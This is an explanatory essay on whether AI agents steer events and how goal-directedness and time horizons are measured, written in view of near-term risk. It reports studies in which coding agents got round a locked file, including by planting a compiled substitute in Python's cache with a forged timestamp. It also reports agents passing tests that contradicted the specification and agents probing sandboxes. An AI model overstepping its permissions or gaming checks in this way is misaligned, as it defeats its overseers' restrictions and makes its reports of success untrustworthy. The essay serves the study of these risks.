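# Whether AI agents already steer events, and what that means for near-term risk

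## What it means for an AI agent to steer, and what has to be judged

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools: it acts, receives the result and chooses its next action. The tools let it edit files, run programs, browse the web and send messages, as well as produce text. Companies now use agents for software engineering, research and customer service, and some agents work for hours without a person approving each step. That raises the questions of how far these systems bring about particular outcomes in the world and how much near-term danger follows.

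Agrawal and Scheurer (2026), in *Door's Locked, Try the Window*, planted bugs in FastAPI, a widely used framework for building web services, and asked coding agents to make the failing tests pass. (A test is a short program that checks whether other code behaves correctly.) In five of the eight tasks, the operating system prevented the agent from changing the file that contained the bug. The request did not mention the lock, so the agent learned of it only when an edit failed. At that point it should have reported the locked file and stopped. In one run, the agent instead tried to change the file's permissions and then to overwrite the file as an administrator, but the system blocked both attempts. It then compiled a corrected copy of the code, placed it in the cache where Python keeps ready-to-run versions of files, and set its timestamp to match the locked original. Python loaded the substitute,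 and the tests passed.

In 30 runs of each of these five tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 bypassed the lock every time, GPT-5.4 in 99% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 89%. With the sentence "Don't edit read only files" added, both Claude models bypassed it in every run and GPT-5.4 in 46%. None of the three bypassed it when explicitly instructed to stop and report. The behaviour also varied by task. On a second codebase, GPT-5.4 never bypassed the lock in three of the four tasks, but did so in 19 of 20 runs of the fourth.

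Most of these detours did fix the bug, so the user arguably got what they had asked for. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed that ambiguity in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests in two standard coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, told the agents to follow the specification and to stop if a test looked flawed, and counted every pass as a violation. GPT-5, a 2025 model, passed 76% of the impossible tasks in a set built from real software projects, but only 2.9% in a matching set of short programming puzzles. In another set from the software projects, giving it the option to hand the task back to a person cut its pass rate from 54% to 9%. A model's propensity is how often, in stated conditions, it does something it is able to do. GPT-5's propensity to violate the specification depended heavily on the conditions.

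### Actions, an outcome and choices

In *Steering systems*, Max H (2023) describes a steering system as one that has a set of actions it can execute and a specification of some outcome, and that chooses actions that lead to that outcome. The post's clearest example is the chess engine Stockfish, whose actions are the legal moves and whose outcome is any position in which the opponent is checkmated. Stockfish steers toward this outcome at both level 1 and level 9, but it is much better at reaching it at level 9. Max H also asks whether the engine would steer around a ban on certain openings and still win.

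The locked file is a restriction of the same kind. The agent's actions were the commands it could run, the outcome was a passing test, and each time it was refused, it made a different choice. Steering means choosing actions to bring about a particular outcome, and changing course when the first attempt is blocked. That outcome is the system's target, whoever or whatever set it. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* gives a more everyday example, in which an agent finds that the best flight is full and checks another airline.

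By this standard, a single text completion, in which a model receives a prompt and returns one answer, probably does not steer anything in the real world, because the model cannot observe what its answer did or try again. Max H argues that the same model becomes a steering system once a developer connects it to outside services and feeds the results back. Most of the agency comes from a small amount of connecting code that one person can write, even though hundreds of engineers may have worked on the model. In 2023 Max H judged such agents far below human level at steering in most meaningful ways, but that judgement is now dated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

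### How an agent works

The model inside an agent reads and changes files only through a surrounding program, called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and its permissions, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and submits the whole prompt to the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a final message.

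An agent with this design needs no extra mechanism to change course. When the operating system refuses an edit, the model receives the refusal as a line of text, and its next output depends on that text. The loop does not distinguish errors caused by technical faults from errors caused by prohibitions, so the model has to tell them apart using its training and instructions. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) includes a check in the loop for whether the outcome has been achieved, which allows an agent to keep going until the test passes.

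The growing prompt also serves as the agent's working memory, and its size is limited. When a long task nears the limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues. Agents may also have separate memory tools. Memory matters for safety because an agent has to keep following a restriction hours after receiving it, and OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs.

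What an agent can affect depends on its action space, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the tools, permissions and systems within its reach. Developers often narrow that space with a sandbox, an isolated computer or a set of restrictions meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. Sandboxes can have gaps by design. The one in Codex covers only the command tool that Codex supplies, so tools that a user adds from elsewhere must enforce their own limits. A persistent agent may also test a sandbox's limits. OpenAI reports that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when a sandbox blocked them, while the long-running model often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox.

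Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This improves performance on hard problems, and people and monitoring software can inspect the text. Outside investigators often cannot see it, though. Agrawal and Scheurer, for example, had no access to the hidden reasoning of the models they tested. The chain of thought may also be misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models learned to obscure their plans to cheat on tests.

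The tendency to press on probably comes partly from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Developers apply it after the model has learned patterns from a vast body of text. For mathematics and code, the score can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct or the tests pass. Such a check rewards only the outcome, unless the designers also score the method. A model can therefore earn a high score in a way the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking.

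Agrawal and Scheurer suggest that training explains their results. Training on code probably rewards passing tests many times over and seldom presents a case where the right answer is to fix the bug and accept a failing test, so the models learn to treat a constraint as one more obstacle. They did not vary the training, so this explanation remains a conjecture. When the request included stopping and reporting, the agents did so. The prompt results fit the training explanation, but they fit equally well a simpler one, that the models follow the user's request too literally.

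### Influence, aims and inner life

An agent steers when it registers a shortfall from some outcome and corrects for it. A storm can redirect many journeys, and a popular spreadsheet program can change how offices keep their accounts, but neither steers in this sense. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, illustrate the distinction with simpler cases. A sponge larva swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner maps a room and starts up when dust accumulates. A grain of sand in a current may trace a similar path, but the best explanation of its movement does not involve a task.

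Chai and Railton describe agency as coming in degrees along seven dimensions: representing the surroundings, directing resources at goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from the gap between expectation and result, and doing all this without outside control. The larva scores low on most of them and cannot plan at all, while a coding agent scores much higher. Goal-directedness, the extent to which a system's behaviour is explained by its use of its abilities to reach a target, also comes in degrees.

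A system can steer toward one thing while influencing another. Scientific American recounts how Facebook's algorithms, which aimed to maximise user engagement, promoted hateful content about the Rohingya minority in Myanmar and helped to fuel ethnic cleansing that killed thousands. The violence was a by-product, so an assessor who looked only for systems that aim at harm would have missed this case.

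Steering does not require consciousness either. We can predict that Stockfish will take an undefended queen without supposing that it experiences anything. The same Scientific American article says there is no reason to expect that more agency will make machines conscious, and attributes the temptation to think so to a human habit of seeing minds in anything that seems human. Desires are a harder case, since philosophers disagree about what a desire is, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* includes forming intentions in its definition of agency. Max H's definition leaves the matter out. Saying that an agent is trying to get past a lock describes how its actions change as obstacles change, whether or not it has experiences or desires.

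### The questions for an assessor

The first thing to judge is whether the system aims at outcomes at all, and one clever detour does not establish that. When the user pasted in the raw error output with "can you fix this?" instead of a written request, GPT-5.4's rate on the five locked-source tasks fell from 99% to 10%, while the Claude models' rates barely moved. Agrawal and Scheurer could not explain the drop. The pasted log may give the model a weaker target, or the behaviour may depend more on wording than on any stable aim. Formal measures of goal-directedness are meant to separate such possibilities, and they are based on many actions together. OpenAI came to a similar view from practice, because in its long runs each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

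An assessor also needs to know how difficult a target the system can reach. Stockfish's two levels have the same aim but achieve vastly different results. Likewise, a weak agent with an alarming target may do less damage than a strong agent given a careless instruction.

Another thing to judge is where the target comes from. Chai and Railton observe that for now people mostly set the goals, while the systems have freedom over sub-goals and plans. People disagree about how reassuring this is. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports two readings. It was published in August 2026 after a run of incidents that included an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI platform Hugging Face. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute pointed to the people who had built agents to find software exploits and placed them in flawed or permissive environments: "You ask an AI system to hack,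 and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, stressed that agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. Both can be right, because Mitchell is describing the target people gave the agents and Hobbhahn is describing how the agents pursued it. An agent can therefore cause damage without any agenda of its own.

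An assessor also has to ask whether many copies of an agent push in the same direction. The effects of a million agents serving a million users with different goals may largely cancel out. But if the agents share a tendency from common training, its effects could add up, even if it is too slight to notice in any one agent and none of them aims at the combined result.

The last question is whether the result could be catastrophic. An agent can clearly aim at outcomes without posing that risk. Stockfish, for example, steers chess games better than any human but endangers nobody, because it can only make chess moves. For agents with wider reach, the outcome to compare against is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop AI systems and cannot easily regain the ability. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would require several capabilities working together over long periods,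 a propensity to use them against human intentions, and a deployment that gives the system access, permissions and something critical to act on. In February 2026, before that summer's incidents, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary integration and robustness.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) treat agency as one of eight properties that contribute to loss of control; others include strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They reviewed 19 studies and rated the case for loss of control overall "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence rather than a probability. The review covers models released up to mid-2025, and none of the studies scored well on whether its findings carry over from the laboratory to real use.

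But the gap between steering events and causing a catastrophe can shrink. Max H expects developers to give agents as many actions as the agents can use, and points out that putting a better model into the same loop can suddenly make the system more capable, even if every component seemed safe alone. Max H thinks the real disagreement is about how much capability a catastrophe would take. Max H believes the truly dangerous strategies are only slightly beyond human ability, while others think they are much further off.

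## Testing whether an agent aims at an outcome

To test whether a system aims at an outcome, an assessor changes the starting point or blocks the usual route, keeps the outcome possible, and sees whether the system still achieves it. A wind-up car that rolls out through a doorway will hit the wall if someone turns it slightly before letting go, whereas a dog will correct its course and may try another door if the first is shut. A fixed routine works only in conditions it happens to fit, so success after many different changes is evidence of an aim. Failure is harder to interpret, because a system can aim at an outcome without having the skill to reach it.

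Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, using agents that work through a command line. They started with tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved and used the same model to identify an assumption behind each solution, such as being able to write to a particular folder. They then broke the assumption without telling the agent, for instance by making the folder read-only, and left the instruction and the criterion for success unchanged. They kept a changed task only if the original solution now failed, an adapted solution worked, and GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once. Seven models each made five attempts at every task before the change and five after it. The table gives their success rates, in per cent, on two of the three task collections.

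| Model | Endless Terminals, unchanged | Endless Terminals, changed | Terminal-Bench 2, unchanged | Terminal-Bench 2, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
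| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 6.9 |

A model that only replayed the original solution would have scored close to zero on the changed tasks. The stronger models did far better, although GPT-5.5 leads partly because the task selection discarded every task it never solved.

The failures seem to come largely from a lack of skill. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each detected a change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. Weaker models more often repeated the approach that had just failed. When Singh and colleagues added a description of the change to the instruction, without advising the models how to respond, the models recovered 72% of the lost performance on average, whereas a system indifferent to the outcome would have had no use for the description.

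### Optimization power

Arriving means little when the target is hard to miss. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how small a target a process has hit. It requires a list of the possible outcomes and a ranking of them by the preferences of the process. The measure, in bits, is then:

optimization power = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ number of possible outcomes)

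If an agent reaches the best of 1,024 outcomes, 1 in 1,024 outcomes is at least as good as the one it reached, which is 10 bits. Reaching the fourth best gives 4 in 1,024, or 8 bits, and reaching the 512th best gives 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good.

The score for the same behavior depends heavily on what the assessor counts as a separate outcome. Suppose a program could turn out in 1,024 ways and only one of them passes all the tests. If the assessor counts each way as an outcome, an agent that produces the passing program scores 10 bits. If the assessor records only "pass" and "fail", there are two outcomes and the agent scores 1 bit. If the assessor divides each of the 1,023 failures into 1,024 varieties, there are more than a million outcomes and the agent scores about 20 bits.

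A later review of the idea, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of a result at least this good if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. A result with a default probability of one in four scores 2 bits, the same as the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Splitting failures into more kinds no longer changes the score, because their total probability stays the same. But the assessor now has to know what would have happened otherwise. If the tests would have passed half the time anyway, the agent's score falls from 10 bits to 1. One commenter on the review pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that finding the right default is the whole problem.

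Optimization power also does not depend on how the agent reached the outcome. An agent that works out a password gets the same score as one that guesses it after a million random attempts, because the outcome is the same. Commenters on the original post objected that the measure did not account for the number of trials, and that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely things. The measure is therefore more useful for describing how narrow a result is than for showing that anything aimed at it.

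To show that an agent has an aim, an observer needs a ranking of outcomes that doesn't come from the result itself. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so an observer who decided afterwards that the coin had "wanted" that sequence would credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore requires that a supposed target improve our predictions by more than it adds in complexity, and that no simpler description work as well. A coin that always lands heads fails the second requirement, because "it always lands heads" predicts the flips just as well as a supposed aim. Talking about aims becomes useful when we can predict where a system will end up better than we can predict the steps it will take.

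### Predicting behaviour from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops a similar idea, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, into a formal measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume that it pursues a certain goal than if we guess at random.

The calculation starts with a decision, such as which way a mouse turns, and a goal, such as getting the cheese. For every level of success the mouse could have, one finds the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.) Maximum entropy refers to this randomness, which keeps the model from assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, these policies give each action a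 probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where utility is a number for how good an outcome is and β is how reliably the mouse pursues it. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random. One then picks the value of β that best predicts the observed choices and calculates:

goal-directedness = average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 ÷ number of available actions)]

The score for several decisions is the sum of their terms. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse goes toward it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward the cheese. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum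 for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because the position of the cheese predicts its movements equally well.

Because β can take any value, an unreliable mouse still scores above zero. The measure gives zero for any outcome the system cannot affect. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues found that scores fell toward zero as they mixed more random moves into a good policy. Scores for the official goal also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the policy remained optimal. More policies do well on an easier goal, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

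The choice of goal matters here as much as the choice of outcomes does for optimization power. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation looks perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would reveal little. If a system aims at something nobody thought to include, its score may be misleadingly low. The calculation also requires running different policies in the system's environment, so an assessor who has only the logs of an incident cannot do it.

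### How much of its ability a model uses

A low score on this measure can still reflect incompetence. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove that ambiguity by estimating what each model could do and asking how much of that ability it used:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of ability − random score)

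Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, full use of its measuring skill would give 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16 cm. The model gains 1 cm over random choices out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model with poor measuring skill can still score 1 if it does as well as that skill allows.

The experiments used three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. One task was to build the tallest possible two-block tower using noisy measurements, which the model could repeat as often as it liked. In another, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. A third task added the building itself, with a 20% chance that an action would fail and a 20% chance of a distracting Wikipedia passage. The last combined all of these. To estimate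 ability, Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the parts of the job separately. For the two-block tower, they recorded the model's errors in estimating a single block's height, then simulated the towers that a builder with errors of that size would choose.

Most of the Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. GPT-4o carried out building plans almost perfectly in isolation but did no better than the other models on the task that combined planning and building. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the full score. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and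 telling it that its answer did not matter made it do worse.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something fairly stable about each model. But stacking blocks is a narrow test, and the study left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies. It also measured only how models pursued the goal in the prompt, not whether they had other aims. A model that has learned in training to keep its answers short may stop measuring because of that competing aim. The 2026 coding agents that kept working around a locked file seemed to put in plenty of effort, but their tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

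### Looking for the goal inside the model

We cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent made a wrong move because it aimed only weakly at the goal or because it had a mistaken picture of its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (February 2026) looked for such a picture inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose internal activity outsiders can record. The model received a grid as text and moved one square at a time toward a goal.

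The first experiment was a version of the basic test. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to the model's performance, but enlarging the grid or adding walls did. On 7 × 7 grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on 15 × 15 grids.

Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within about two squares of its true position. On average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map reconstructed by the probe. They concluded that many failures came from an imprecise internal picture of the grid rather than from not aiming at the goal.

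That conclusion needs some caution because two of the four directions in an open grid often lead toward the goal, so an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the true grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. Reading information from a model does not show that the model uses it. When the researchers altered the internal activity to move the goal or the agent on the map, the model's choices changed only if they intervened in every layer at once. The probes make it more plausible that the model was heading for a goal it represented internally, but they have not yet shown that this representation drives its behaviour.

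### Keeping a goal over a long task

An agent may start a long task aiming at its assigned goal and later drift from it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated investment fund. Each agent managed a portfolio with a stated goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, while emails and news articles pushed it toward a conflicting one, such as maximising profit. These messages never directly told the agent to change its goal. Some runs exceeded 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Drift was scored from 0, meaning the agent invested as it had without pressure, to 1, the largest possible departure.

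When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted. Their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. A more emphatic prompt greatly reduced the drift. In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit temporarily, for up to 64 simulated quarters, and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest condition it failed to sell many of those it already held, and its score for drift through inaction reached 0.72.

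To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most drift scores fell substantially, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the models were continuing the pattern of their past behaviour, although most correlations were not statistically significant.

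If that is right, long stretches of consistent behaviour are weaker evidence of an aim than they appear, because an agent under steady pressure can stay on target by repeating what it did last time. To distinguish pursuing an aim from repeating past behaviour, a test must include a change that makes repetition fail, such as the switch from profit back to emissions.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. All except GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with almost no drift. But Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the settings. Several others put new money into the right stocks but kept the stocks they already held. Some of this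 may have been a misunderstanding, because GPT-5-mini recovered fully once the prompt made clear that existing holdings counted as part of the budget. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents only had to order a queue of patients, most recovered easily. Inherited drift matters in practice because agents often continue work that another agent began.

### Whether goals are only in the observer's description

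Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness is impossible to measure objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's arguments is that behaviour doesn't settle how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. We can always add another condition to the description, and the behaviour so far will fit both versions. Another argument is that modelling what several agents believe about each other quickly becomes too complex to calculate. If two mice compete for the cheese and one turns away, for example, the other has to judge whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one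 of two tasks, and used classifiers to try to identify the task from each network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The classifiers did no better than chance.

The experiment is the weakest part of the case. Networks can learn the same task with very different weights, so failing to read a goal from the raw weights does not show that a working model's activity contains no trace of one. The argument about several agents is about a serious practical limit, since companies increasingly deploy agents together, but a quantity that is hard to calculate is not necessarily subjective.

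The argument about description is stronger. No finite set of observations identifies a single goal, and every measure above depends on which outcomes the assessor chose to consider. Experiments can still separate the descriptions that matter. "Make the tests pass" and "follow the specification" predict the same behaviour in ordinary coding tasks, but different behaviour when the tests contradict the specification, as they did in *ImpossibleBench*. Once the assessor has fixed the goal and the comparison, anyone who does the calculation will get the same result, just as speed can be measured once a frame of reference is fixed. For example, the mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19.

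So goal-directedness is always relative to a stated target, comparison and setting, and a score without them means very little. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if the assumptions are explicit. They would rather place agents in realistic simulations and observe how persistently the agents behave under different constraints. This is close to the basic test on a larger scale.

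### Common mistakes in judging aim

The easiest mistake is to take weak ability for lack of aim. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with ordinary reinforcement learning, which raised its success from 36% to 57% on unchanged tasks but only from 7% to 11% on changed ones. When they included changed tasks in the training, success on those tasks rose to 28%. The goals were of the same kind throughout, so the model had probably become better at finding out what had gone wrong. An assessor who had dismissed the earlier model as aimless would have been unprepared for the later one. Before concluding that an agent lacks an aim, it is worth testing the necessary skills separately or telling the agent what the obstacle is.

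Strong performance does not prove that an agent aims at an outcome. A model with a long time horizon can complete long tasks, but it might not reach the outcome if its usual method failed. For example, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the unchanged Endless Terminals tasks but 13 percentage points worse on the changed ones.

An assessor can also mistake a means for an end. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can influence its final goal only through some intermediate state, it will appear at least as goal-directed toward that state as toward the goal. In one of the grids that Arghal and colleagues built, the agent picked up a key in every run when a locked door blocked the way, but in only 17% of runs when they removed the door. This suggests that it picked up the key mainly to open the door. The key still had some influence without the door, since 75% of the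 agent's wrong moves were toward it. An assessor can run the same check on an agent that collects passwords or permissions by making them useless for the task and seeing whether the agent still collects them.

A model that keeps to its goal in one setting may not do so in another. In experiments by Menon and colleagues, Qwen3-235B was among the better models at keeping to its original goal when a user directly contradicted it, but it was also one of the most likely to inherit another agent's drift from the goal. In some transcripts, models recognised that they were being tested, which may have affected their behaviour.

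Goal drift can make an agent either more or less safe. An agent that loses its goal may also lose the restrictions that came with it. But Menon and colleagues point out that drift currently limits how long a model could keep up a deception, and that a model that holds firmly to its goal may be harder to correct when the goal is wrong.

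## Measuring how hard a target agents can reach

Optimization power is hard to calculate for a real task because nobody can list all the possible outcomes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes a more practical approach and measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. A longer horizon generally means the model can reach harder targets, although some long tasks are merely tedious.

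### From human hours to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scored every attempt, and the researchers converted partial scores into success or failure.

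To find the length of a task, METR timed skilled professionals as they attempted it. The length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average in which one very slow attempt counts for less. Each model then attempted each task about eight times. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

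Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of length, so going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten to twenty. When t equals h, the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%, whatever the value of β, so the horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

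The same curve gives success rates for tasks of other lengths. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8 to 1. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and β is 1. Its chance of success on a 54-hour task is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 33%. On a 270-hour task it is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or 9%, though it would be 14% with a β of 0.8. With a β of 1, the model reaches 80% on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The 99% figure is unreliable because Kwa and colleagues had too little data to measure horizons at very high success rates.

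People often misread these numbers. The method ignores how long the model takes, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 27 hours. Tasks of the same length also vary widely in difficulty, so a model may solve some 27-hour tasks every time and others never, rather than having a 50% chance on each.

### How fast horizons have grown

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, raised the number of tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of older models. The table shows some of the results, in minutes.

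| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026. They used a new set of harder tasks that still had checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold growth in a year. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025.

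Some of the difference may come from the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, even though most of the models were the same.

The growth rate is better established than any single horizon, largely because few people have completed the longest tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* that take eight hours or more, and the rest had estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to include the uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62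 hours. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

Doubling the length of task an agent can complete may also not always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, then compared this with how long the task took people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The flat range is also far below current horizons, so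 it casts more doubt on the gains of 2023 and 2024 than on recent ones.

Part of the growth came from models getting better at changing course. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them, the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. A later model, o1, did this in only 2 of 32 failed runs. Its most common failure was giving up too early, which happened in 16 runs. The comparison is rough because o1 was failing at harder tasks, but it fits the evidence from Singh and colleagues that stronger models more often revise their strategy after hitting an obstacle.

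### Tasks without a quick check

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at similar rates on both.

The November 2026 update added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. By contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that on coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They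 also found that models are improving on the tasks that are hard to score.

Assessments of individual models now reflect this divide. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, but only "on verifiable tasks". METR based this judgement mainly on information from Anthropic and on a contest to train a small language model in the shortest time.

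Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the gap, because it needs a score, and it may take months to learn whether a research direction was good. The lack of a check also hurts an agent during the task, because an agent that has chosen a dull research question gets no signal, such as a failing test, that it has something to correct.

### What happens in real research work

Company records can show how agents do on work that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the research tasks that the company's staff gave to agents. In October 2026, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates also varied with the kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

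These figures suggest a horizon of about 2.6 hours, a tenth of METR's 27. This estimate is based on the 46% success rate, taking three hours as the typical length and again assuming a β of 1.

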